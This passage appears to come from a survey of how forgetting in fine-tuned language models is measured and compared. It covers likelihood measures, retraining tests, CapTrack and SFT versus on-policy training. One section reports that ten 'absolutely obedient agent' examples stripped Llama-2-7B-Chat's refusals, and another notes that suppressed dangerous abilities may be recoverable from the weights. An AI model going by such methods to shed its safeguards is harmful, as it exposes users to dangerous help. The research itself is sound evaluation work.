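The base and fine-tuned models must get the same examples, because the base model may improve too. Suppose the base model scores 80% without examples and 82% with them, and the fine-tuned model scores 60% and 79%. The drop shrinks from 20 points to 3 when both models get examples. If only the fine-tuned model got them, the drop would appear to be 1 point. The test also needs several sets and orders of examples, since Verma changed one model's MMLU score by 34 points by reordering the same five examples.

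Three solved examples in a prompt can teach a simple labelling task to a model that has never seen it, so passing the task with their help doesn't prove that the ability survived fine-tuning. Prompting with examples is a more reliable test of factual knowledge, because an example that gives the capital of France doesn't help a model name the capital of Mongolia.

If the examples don't help, fine-tuning may have erased the ability or made the model worse at using examples. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* cites work by Wang and others, who found that models fine-tuned for a task with a fixed output format failed at other tasks, such as answering questions, even with examples in the prompt.

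The Greek study shows that a model can fail to respond to a prompt and still have the ability being tested. An early version of the Qwen model, trained to reason only in Greek, received 1,000 Greek questions with an explicit instruction to reason in English, and it never did. When the questions themselves were in English, it reasoned in English on 99.3% of them, so it had kept the ability but no longer responded to the instruction. Kirouane and Petrocheilos hadn't tried worked examples, so another prompt might have succeeded on the Greek questions too.

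### Measuring the likelihood of the right answer

A model may assign the right answer a substantial probability without ever generating it. An evaluator can check this by appending the right answer to the question and reading off the probability of each token in the answer. Doing the same for plausible wrong answers shows whether the model still assigns the right one a higher probability.

This comparison can detect knowledge that doesn't show up in a model's ordinary answers. Palit and colleagues trained a very small network on two sets of facts whose answers came from different halves of its vocabulary, then on new facts with answers from only one half. The network stopped giving the old answers from the other half. But when they compared only the answers in that half, the correct answer still ranked first for most of those facts.

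A low probability is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the fact or may now start every reply with "Let me think", which leaves little probability for an answer in the first position. A rise can mislead too. When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on documents stating new facts, its recall of old facts at first improved slightly, although the training included none of them. The documents had made the model more likely to continue with some kind of answer, which helped wherever it already ranked the right answer above other answers.

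#### Forgetting as a rise in log perplexity

The same probabilities can measure forgetting on ordinary text, with no questions at all. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Forgetting in Language Model Fine-Tuning with Statistical Analysis of Example Associations*, define forgetting as the rise in log perplexity (the average negative log probability per token) on an example from the model's earlier training data:

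forgetting = log perplexity after fine-tuning − log perplexity before it

A rise of 0.1 means perplexity has gone up by about 10.5%. Zero or a negative value means no forgetting. Computing the measure requires the earlier training data, so Jin and Ren used OLMo models, whose developers published that data.

Across all pairings of a new task with an earlier example, multiplying one number for the task by one number for the example accounted for 65% of the variation in forgetting in one set-up and 74% in the other. This means that some tasks cause more forgetting of almost all examples, and some examples are easily forgotten whatever the model learns next. Exceptions included groups of examples that were forgotten almost only when the model trained on TruthfulQA.

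#### Cross-entropy against the base model's predictions

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting* replaces the text's real next token with the one the base model predicts:

forgetting = −average over positions of log(probability the fine-tuned model gives to the base model's predicted token)

This measure is the cross-entropy between the base model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's. The paper gives three reasons for preferring it to cross-entropy against the real text. The base model may have predicted the text poorly, so there was little to forget. Improvements on some passages can hide losses on others. And the real next token may have been improbable to begin with, in which case fine-tuning may hardly change its probability even as it changes the continuation the model rates most likely.

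The value isn't zero for an unchanged model, because the base model is rarely certain of its own predictions. If it gave its preferred token a probability of 0.5 everywhere, its score against itself would be 0.69. A fine-tuned model that gave the same tokens a probability of 0.8 would score 0.22, so greater confidence can push the score below that of a model that has forgotten nothing. The fine-tuned model's score is therefore best reported alongside the base model's own score.

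To support the measure, the paper compares a Llama 2 chat model before and after fine-tuning on instructions. Accuracy on the harder ARC questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the two versions chose the same answer on only 67.2% of the questions. The paper treats the other 32.8% as questions on which the fine-tuned model newly succeeded or failed, but some of these could be switches from one wrong answer to another, which are neither gains nor losses. Given these figures, between about 2% and 17% of the questions went from right to wrong.

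#### Why likelihood and accuracy disagree

Accuracy under greedy decoding depends on which answer is most probable, while likelihood measures depend on how much probability each token gets. If the probability of a correct one-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, log perplexity on that token rises by 0.41, but the model still gives the correct answer. If the correct answer falls from 0.48 to 0.46 and a wrong one rises from 0.46 to 0.48, log perplexity rises by only 0.04, but the model now gives the wrong answer.

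Averaging over a long text can also hide a decisive change. Suppose a worked solution has 100 tokens, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of one crucial digit from 0.9 to 0.05 without affecting the rest. Log perplexity rises by only 0.03, but the model will now usually get the problem wrong. Conversely, a model that has learned a chatty style may predict encyclopedia articles less well even if it remembers every fact in them.

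Neither likelihood measure separates suppression from erasure, because a model that has only stopped writing a certain kind of text also gives that text a low probability. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They trained a small model on English and French, fine-tuned it on English alone, and measured how well it predicted English text that followed a French passage. To do this well, the model has to understand French but doesn't have to write it. The model quickly got worse at predicting French text, but its ability to use French to predict English lasted longer.

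### Retraining briefly

The most intrusive test is to train the model again briefly and see how fast the ability returns. Zheng and colleagues built a data set for this purpose, made up of invented people, each with six attributes, including a birthday, birth city and employer. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about people from that group, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Its score on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

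They then fine-tuned the model for a single pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even at the end of the training on new people, its accuracy recovered to 96%. The retraining couldn't have supplied the answers, because the two halves didn't overlap and a person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's. The 10% and the 96% aren't directly comparable, since the 10% is the average probability of the correct first token and the 96% is the share of answers that were exactly right. Even so, the 96% is strong evidence that most of the facts had survived.

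The formal definition of spurious forgetting follows this design. Forgetting is spurious if performance on the old task falls after training on the new one, then returns to its old level after training on further data that shares no knowledge with either task.

Their experiment on refusals is less convincing. Ten training examples that gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the identity of an absolutely obedient agent lowered its safety score, the percentage of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, from 100% to 0%. Another ten examples, with refusals written by the original model, raised the score to about 99%. But refusing is a single habit rather than a collection of separate facts, so a model that had never had it might learn it from ten examples. A model might also learn from them to refuse everything, which would give it a perfect score on harmful requests. Giving the same examples to a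 model without safety training would test the first possibility, and adding harmless requests to the evaluation would test the second.

When the ability is a skill, the main safeguard is a comparison with an untrained or otherwise suitable control, because practice on some problems helps with others. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) fine-tuned story-writing models until they had apparently lost the ability to handle stories with a twist, then trained them on such stories again. The models needed fewer examples than a control model and ended with a lower prediction error, so something useful had survived the fine-tuning.

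If the ability doesn't return, the retraining may have been too short or used the wrong examples. If it returns slowly, the result is more informative when the control learns at the same speed, because the fine-tuned model then has no measurable advantage left from its earlier training.

### Old facts that return by themselves

When a model recalls old facts after retraining, the retraining examples may have taught it those facts again. Palit and colleagues ruled out this explanation in a case where recall returned without any examples of the old facts. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose cities, employers and other attributes came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it only on new people whose attributes came from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. An evaluator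 who tested only at the low point would have greatly overestimated the lasting damage.

The explanation is that the new facts' answers all come from one list, so early training shifts the model's internal states for every fact, old and new, in a direction that favours that list. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the new answers outscore the old ones. Once the model has to tell the new people apart, the shared shift interferes with this, and training partly reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

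In their smallest model, the recovery depended on three conditions:

- The internal representations of the facts had to share a common part. With less in common, the old facts faded gradually.
- The new answers had to come from one region of the vocabulary. When they came from all of it, there was again only gradual forgetting.
- The network had to include normalisation, which rescales internal states to a fixed size. Without it, the old facts collapsed and never returned.

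Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on real facts it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on these facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. It did not recover when the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers. They suggest that the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the shared push stays useful and training never reverses it. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways and they tested only one small model.

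Most of the facts that never came back were still in the model. Removing the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of them, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit contains no information about the old facts, so it can't have retaught them. It also lowered recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned those, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model did at the same accuracy on the new ones.

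#### Fast suppression and slow drift

Hidden knowledge can eventually decline if fine-tuning continues long enough. Luo and colleagues studied this with an artificial grammar, which let them delete some rules from the fine-tuning data and track how the model handled those rules. The model soon stopped writing sequences that used the deleted rules, but its internal representations of them stayed almost unchanged, and it could still use the rules to interpret a sequence. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

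The time until suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the representations changed was inversely proportional to its square. Tripling the learning rate therefore makes suppression about 3 times as fast and the change in representations about 9 times as fast. Luo and colleagues attribute suppression to updates that keep pushing in the same direction, and the change in representations to random variation between updates, which adds up more slowly.

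In the bilingual model, the separation was much shorter. French almost vanished from the output well before 100 steps of training on English, and the model's representations of French began to deteriorate after about 100 steps. If French returned to the training data before this deterioration began, the model recovered it immediately, but after that it relearned French much less well. A brief retraining test can therefore show spurious forgetting at one checkpoint and real loss at a later one. This evidence comes mainly from small models fine-tuned on a narrower range of material they had already learned. In larger models trained to write code, Luo and colleagues found a similar separation only in limited cases.

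### When an inaccessible ability counts as lost

Some fine-tuning does damage that a change of format can't explain. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, selected facts that a small Qwen model answered correctly under many different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on other facts it knew and facts it didn't. Accuracy on the selected facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out of the training data but kept the same question format, accuracy stayed high.

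The damage depended on how much the new facts resembled the old ones. Training on 10,000 invented places lowered accuracy on known facts by 10.3 points when the places had names like "Bergadena", built from pieces of real place names, and by 2.1 points when they had random identifiers. With a million places, the drop was 39 points for the realistic names and at most 4 for the identifiers. Similar names have similar internal representations, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can push the model towards placing Milan there.

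When a model wrongly answers a question it used to get right, Kaplan and colleagues count the error as a hallucination, even if the model still stores the correct answer. They concede that some of these errors may reflect poorer recall rather than erased knowledge. The distinction makes no difference to someone who asks where Milan is and gets the answer "Greece".

For a finished product, the relevant forget ratio comes from the prompts and settings that people will actually use, with no credit for answers that only a special test can recover. Users can't retrain the model or edit its weights, and most won't try five versions of a question. Lost refusals should be judged the same way, because a model that now helps with harmful requests is unsafe even if ten examples could repair it.

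A developer deciding how to repair a fine-tuned model needs to know which abilities survive, because a better prompt may recover them with far fewer resources than another round of training. Hidden knowledge also matters when fine-tuning was meant to remove a dangerous ability. Luo and colleagues point out that suppressing a behaviour doesn't necessarily remove the representations behind it, and someone with access to the weights could try to bring it back. The evaluator should therefore use the most intrusive test available and count the ability as present if the test restores it.

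A report can serve both purposes by stating the drop in ordinary use and the mildest intervention that reduced it. For the invented model above, the report would give a fall from 80% to 60% with the usual prompt and from 82% to 79% with worked examples.

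## Comparing forgetting across models and training methods

A developer choosing between two fine-tuned models, or two ways of training one model, needs forgetting scores that differ only because the models forgot different amounts. Published scores rarely meet this condition, because the models may have started with different accuracies, known different test items before fine-tuning, learned different amounts during it, or answered in different formats.

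### Why two scores may not be comparable

Suppose fine-tuning lowers one model's accuracy from 10% to 7% and another's from 90% to 80%. The second model dropped more in points (10 compared with 3), but the first dropped more relative to its starting accuracy (30% compared with 11%). For someone who has to correct the errors, the second model's change is worse, because it makes twice as many errors as before, while the first makes about 3% more.

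On a multiple-choice test, equal drops in accuracy can be different shares of a model's score above chance. With four options, guessing alone gives 25%. A model that falls 7.5 points from 40% to 32.5% loses half of its 15-point margin over chance, while one that falls 7.5 points from 85% to 77.5% loses an eighth of its 60-point margin.

Forget ratios are hard to compare because two models rarely answer the same items correctly before fine-tuning. Suppose a test has 300 easy items and 500 hard ones. A weak model initially answers only the easy items correctly, and a strong model answers all 800 correctly. After fine-tuning, each model gets wrong 5% of the easy items and 20% of the hard items it had answered correctly. The weak model's forget ratio is 5%. The strong model loses 15 easy items and 100 hard ones, so its ratio is 14%, almost three times as high, even though the two models lost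 the same share of the items both had answered correctly.

Differences in format can have a similar effect. Harmon and colleagues found that models with extra pre-training on code or mathematics appeared to forget far more when given a chat-style prompt without worked examples than when given worked examples, largely because their answers broke the required format. The researchers also averaged the weights of OpenThinker3, a reasoning model, with those of the model it came from. The merged model showed heavy forgetting in every category, but it often repeated words or numbers without reaching an answer. Ranking it against models that gave ordinary wrong answers would compare collapse with forgetting.

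Finally, a model can score low on forgetting because it learned little. Intellect-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, had an overall forgetting score of only 1.3%, one of the best results in the study. But its gains were also small, at 1.4%, and it had barely improved on the mathematics it was supposed to learn. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training hardly changed the model.

### Making scores comparable

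With item-level results, the evaluator can calculate forget ratios on only the items that both models answered correctly before fine-tuning. In the example with easy and hard items, both models would then have a forget ratio of 5%. But if one model is weak, the shared items will be mostly easy, so the strong model's losses on hard items need to be counted separately.

Without item-level results, the best substitute is the ceiling that Harmon and colleagues report next to each score. The ceiling is their estimate of the share of items the model knew before fine-tuning. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of general models further pre-trained on code. The last column is computed from the other two.

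| Weights | Forgetting | Ceiling | Forgetting as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8% | 50.9% | 13.4% |
| 7 billion | 7.6% | 60.4% | 12.6% |
| 14 billion | 8.0% | 71.8% | 11.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.4% | 74.6% | 8.6% |

The smallest model forgot a smaller share of the test than the model with 14 billion weights, but a larger share of what it had known before fine-tuning. These two models show that the ceiling on how much a model can forget can change a ranking long before any model reaches it. Harmon and colleagues conclude that ceilings had little influence on their findings because no model came close to its maximum, but that evidence is not enough to support the conclusion.

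Forgetting as a share of its ceiling is less useful when the ceiling is low. In free-form mathematics, the smallest model's forgetting was 4.6% and its ceiling was 8.4%, so it appeared to lose more than half of its skill, though it had little to begin with. Reporting both points and ratios lets readers notice such cases.

Comparisons should also include results for each task. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning had an overall forgetting score of 9.3%, but its score was 29.0% for "Culture" and 3.3% for multiple-choice mathematics. Even these category labels are broad. "Culture" contains only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, and "Knowledge" includes a test of counting objects. The researchers grouped tests partly by how similar their forgetting was, which makes the categories look more distinct than they would if the grouping were independent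 of the results.

To account for how much each model learned, the evaluator can plot each training run's gain on the new task against its retention of earlier abilities. A training method usually needs several runs, because changing its learning rate or other settings can move it along a curve from little learning and little forgetting to a lot of both. With only one run per method, the evaluator can't tell a better method from a more cautious setting. If one method retains more at every level of gain, it is better for that task, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on how much gain the developer needs.

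### About thirty public models

Harmon and colleagues compared about 30 public models with the versions their developers started from. The main text refers to 12 benchmarks, divided into nearly 100 smaller tests, while an appendix lists 18 data sets, including six of free-form mathematics. The table shows the range of overall forgetting for each kind of training.

| Kind of training | Pairs | Overall forgetting | Highest score |
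|---|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code or mathematics | 5 | 6.4% to 12.9% | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7% to 13.0% | Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct 3B |
| Reasoning training of a pre-trained model | 5 | 5.4% to 21.4% | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 5 | 2.6% to 7.7% | s1.1 7B |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 7 | 1.3% to 28.8% | OpenMath2 8B |

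Forgetting was low in 22 of these 31 pairs, moderate in 7 and high in 2, by the study's cut-offs of 10% and 20%. Harmon and colleagues contrast this with the severe forgetting in much of the earlier research, and suggest that academic experiments on sequences of tasks differ from the way developers train models. Selection may also explain part of the contrast. A company that finds severe damage in a model will probably retrain it before release, so a sample of released models contains few failures.

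The two highest scores need careful interpretation. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct often ignored the requested format and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. When the researchers extracted answers with a language model instead of pattern matching, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct stood out less, while the other trends stayed the same. However, the extracting model saw the correct answer, which might have made its extraction too lenient.

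OpenMath2 is listed among the models trained from an instruction-tuned version. But its ceilings match those of the pre-trained Llama 3.1 in every category the two share, so the comparison seems to use the pre-trained model as its baseline. Harmon and colleagues included worked examples in the prompts for pre-trained models but not for instruction-tuned ones, so part of OpenMath2's 28.8% could come from the change of prompt.

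The study is most useful for showing where losses occur in models people use. It is less suited to finding the causes, because the models differ in starting point, training data, size and method all at once. Models trained on a narrow range of subjects tended to forget more than those trained on a mixture, and models trained on little data forgot little. Among models trained on large amounts of data, no single factor explained the differences in forgetting.

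### CapTrack's three groups of abilities

Thede and colleagues controlled more of these factors by doing the training themselves. They took seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, and trained them on legal or medical data. Supervised fine-tuning used 60,000 examples, and preference optimisation used 126,000.

Their test suite, CapTrack, draws about 19,300 samples from 28 existing benchmarks and sorts abilities into three groups:

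- "CAN" covers what a model can do with an ideal prompt, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- "WILL" covers what it does by default, such as refusing, leaving out information or writing at length.
- "HOW" covers how reliably it carries out instructions, such as keeping to a format, using tools or citing sources.

The suite reports every result as a percentage change from the same model's score before training. A fall of less than 1% counts as no forgetting, 1% to 5% as minor, 5% to 10% as moderate, 10% to 20% as major and more than 20% as catastrophic.

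CapTrack's labels don't match those of Harmon and colleagues. Suppose a model's accuracy on a free-form test falls from 40% to 34%, and it answers no new items correctly. The losses are 6% of all items, which Harmon and colleagues would call low, but the relative drop in accuracy is 15%, which counts as major forgetting in CapTrack.

The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's multilingual score fell by 16.4%, which is major forgetting under CapTrack's bands, even though its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed and its IFEval score rose by 0.7%. The fall is relative to the model's starting score, so the same percentage would mean a loss of 13 points for a model that had scored 80%, but less than 7 points for one that had scored 40%.

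A severity band also doesn't show whether a change is harmful. Supervised fine-tuning on legal data reduced the Gemma models' verbosity by 39.3%, which falls in the catastrophic band even if users prefer shorter replies. Averaging all the changes into one forgetting score would hide such cases.

Across the study, supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than preference optimisation. The Llama models' multilingual scores fell by as much as 29.4% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with about 9% after preference optimisation in the affected models. Preference optimisation after supervised fine-tuning also reversed some of the forgetting. For example, it reduced the Llama models' loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%.

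Using CapTrack, Thede and colleagues found no consistent link between model size and forgetting, whereas Harmon and colleagues mostly found less forgetting in larger models. The results are compatible because CapTrack covers many behaviours that a knowledge test doesn't. Together they suggest size may protect some abilities but not others.

CapTrack uses judges to grade 14 of its 52 measures. Across 10 judges, the relative changes had an average standard deviation of only 1.1 points. Comparing each fine-tuned model with its original version removes a judge's constant bias, such as a tendency to give low marks, but not a bias that affects only the fine-tuned model, for instance because its replies have become shorter.

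In the same study, averaging each fine-tuned model's weights with its original weights reduced forgetting, as did using LoRA with different ranks. Both methods also reduced the improvement on legal tasks, so a forgetting score alone would have favored the version that changed least from the original model.

### Choosing settings by gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues turn this trade-off into a rule for choosing training settings. They define three quantities:

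gain = accuracy on the new task after training − accuracy on it before

retention change = average accuracy on earlier abilities after training − the same average before

joint utility = gain + retention change

In one experiment, researchers used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools and measured retention on six other tests. The table compares two settings, with results averaged over three training runs for each. Batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update, and a negative retention change is a net drop.

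| | Higher learning rate, batch size 64 | Lower learning rate, batch size 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on tool calls | 67.35% | 66.32% |
| Gain | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Retention change | −10.7 | −1.4 |
| Joint utility | 15.4 | 23.7 |

Training at the lower learning rate gave a score 1.03 points lower on the new task, tool calling, but preserved 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. The tool-calling test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question per run. A developer who selected by new-task score alone would have chosen the higher learning rate, gaining one correct answer and losing about 9 points of general ability.

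Selecting settings by new-task score doesn't always cause so much forgetting. In the main experiments, which measured nine earlier abilities, it raised SFT's gain on chemistry questions by 2.2 points and added 7.1 points of forgetting. On tool calls and the bar exam, both rules led to the same SFT settings. A developer can't know which case applies without measuring retention.

Joint utility gives equal weight to one point on the new task and one point on the average of earlier abilities. With nine earlier abilities, a 9-point loss in one of them lowers the average by only 1 point, so a 1-point gain on the new task offsets it. That would be a bad trade for a product that depends on the lost ability. Joshi and colleagues also offer a second rule, which sets a maximum acceptable drop and selects the largest gain within it. This rule suits a developer with a fixed tolerance for damage, but it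 also relies on an average unless each ability has its own limit.

The chemistry results show that a small drop in the average can hide a large drop in one ability. With the settings selected by joint utility, SFT lowered the average of the nine abilities by only 1.4 points. The score for following instructions fell by 9 points, but programming rose by almost 6 and offset much of the loss.

#### Three tests in place of nine

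Testing nine abilities for every combination of settings takes a lot of computing. Because most of the abilities rose and fell together, Joshi and colleagues tried choosing settings by testing only three of them. Of the 84 possible sets of three, 23 led to the same settings for chemistry as the full suite. From those 23 they picked the set of MMLU, MATH and a test of refusing harmful prompts, which also led to the same settings as the full suite for tool calls and the bar exam.

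Their pick was slightly lucky, since only 12 of the 23 sets succeeded on both other tasks. However, each mistake lowered joint utility by less than 1.4 points.

A developer can use three tests to narrow down the settings, but still needs to run the full suite on the chosen model to check for damage. In the chemistry example, scores on the three tests fell by an average of 1.5 points, close to the 1.4-point drop across the full suite, but none of the three measures instruction following, which fell by 9 points.

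Joshi and colleagues also cut the search from 21 training configurations per task to 4. They started with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate, then tried lower rates if retention had dropped by more than 2 points and higher rates otherwise. The shorter search found the best SFT setting for chemistry and tool calls, but lost 2.7 points of joint utility on the bar exam.

Held-out tests were still needed to detect catastrophic forgetting, because neither the size of the weight change nor the prediction error on the new task distinguished the runs where it occurred from the others.

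### Does supervised fine-tuning forget more than on-policy training?

These methods matter most in a current dispute about why models forget. SFT is off-policy, meaning the model learns from responses that someone else wrote. In on-policy training, the model learns from its own responses. The best-known example is reinforcement learning. Another is self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model writes an answer without seeing the example response. A slowly updated copy of the model, which does see the example, predicts each next token of that answer, and the model learns to match those predictions.

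#### The case for on-policy training

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on-policy. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) introduced SDFT to bring the same advantage to training on example responses.

*RL's Razor* reports that forgetting increases with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned model and its base model on the new task. KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same responses and is zero if those probabilities are always equal.

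An invented example shows why on-policy training might keep this divergence small. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, in various wordings, and uses a particular expert's wording only 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning could make it always correct by making its existing correct wordings more likely. If the proportions among those wordings stay the same, the divergence, averaged over the fine-tuned model's answers, is log(1/0.4), or 0.9. SFT on the expert's answers could also make the model always correct, but only in the expert's wording, which gives a divergence of log(1/0.001), or 6.9.

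*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) approaches the question theoretically, treating a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. It proves that SFT's objective drives the share of old behaviour towards zero, while the kind of objective behind reinforcement learning preserves it, except for some loss where the two behaviours overlap. Intuitively, SFT on examples of the new task does nothing to preserve behaviour that never appears in them.

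SFT can cause far more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Joshi and colleagues repeated one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which Llama-3.1-8B learns to answer MMLU questions. With the learning rate from the original training script, SFT raised the MMLU score by 9.3 points but lowered scores on five other tests by an average of 33.0 points. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, raised the MMLU score by 12.0 points and lowered the other scores by an average of 1.2. GRPO had no explicit penalty for moving away from the base model, so such a penalty can't explain why it caused so little forgetting.

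#### The tuning objection

Joshi and colleagues then changed only SFT's learning rate and batch size. The table shows the gain on the new task and then the change in retention for four of Chen and colleagues' settings.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, new settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
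| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The new settings removed most of the forgetting in all four cases. For the larger model on MMLU, they also increased the gain, so the original settings were poor. This is strong evidence against the claim that SFT must cause heavy forgetting because it is off-policy.

However, the table doesn't compare the methods equally, because SFT used new settings while GRPO has only one result per task. Even so, GRPO gained more and retained more than SFT for the smaller model on MMLU, and it retained more but gained less on IFEval.

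The objection is also compatible with the reported link between forgetting and divergence. A lower learning rate normally keeps a model closer to its base model, so careful SFT may succeed for the same reason that on-policy training does. Joshi and colleagues found no useful signal in the size of the weight changes, but that doesn't test the link, since a small change in the weights can alter a model's answers more than a large one. The theoretical result doesn't contradict theirs either, because it concerns where SFT's objective leads if training continues, and they stopped after two passes through the data.

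#### Where on-policy training keeps an advantage

The study's fairest comparison is between SFT and SDFT, because Joshi and colleagues tuned both methods and selected their settings by joint utility. The results cover Qwen2.5-7B and nine earlier abilities.

| New task | Method | Gain | Net drop in earlier abilities | Joint utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
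| Tool calls | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.8 |
| Tool calls | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 21.3 |

SDFT and SFT are about equal on chemistry and tool calls, given that gains varied by 1 to 3 points between seeds. On the bar exam, SDFT produced larger gains and about half as much forgetting. The difference in forgetting was largest in mathematics, where accuracy fell by 2 points with SDFT and 19 with SFT. Instruction-following scores fell by about 23 points with both methods, so training a model on its own responses did not protect every ability.

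SDFT's advantage over SFT also depends on how much forgetting the developer will accept. With a limit of 2 points on the bar exam, SDFT gained 8.6 points and SFT gained 7.3, a difference within the noise. With a limit of 3 points, SDFT gained 18.5 and SFT still gained 7.3. In a model with 14 billion weights, SDFT also produced a larger gain and a smaller drop than SFT on this exam.

SDFT was safer when the settings were less than ideal. After mild forgetting began (a drop of more than 2 points), the learning rate could rise further before forgetting became catastrophic (a drop of more than 12), and the drops past that point were less severe. This gives developers who can't test retention at many settings a good reason to prefer SDFT. But it can still cause heavy forgetting, and it takes about 1.9 times as much compute to train with as SFT. It also has an extra setting, which gave it twice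 as many candidate runs in this comparison.

The broader studies add weaker evidence. Harmon and colleagues found negligible differences between public reasoning models trained with SFT and with reinforcement learning, but those models also differed in data, size and starting point. Thede and colleagues found much less forgetting with preference optimisation than with SFT. Both methods used fixed collections of examples, so training on outside data doesn't always cause heavy forgetting. However, they used one training configuration for all models, and the ranking of the two methods might change if each had its own best settings.

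A more decisive experiment would give SFT, SDFT and reinforcement learning the same number of trial settings, choose among them by the same rule and repeat each chosen setting with several seeds. It would compare retention at equal gain and measure each model's divergence from the base model. If SFT and on-policy runs with equal gain and equal divergence forgot the same amount, divergence would explain forgetting better than the source of the training responses. If SFT still forgot more, on-policy training would have an advantage that careful tuning can't reproduce.
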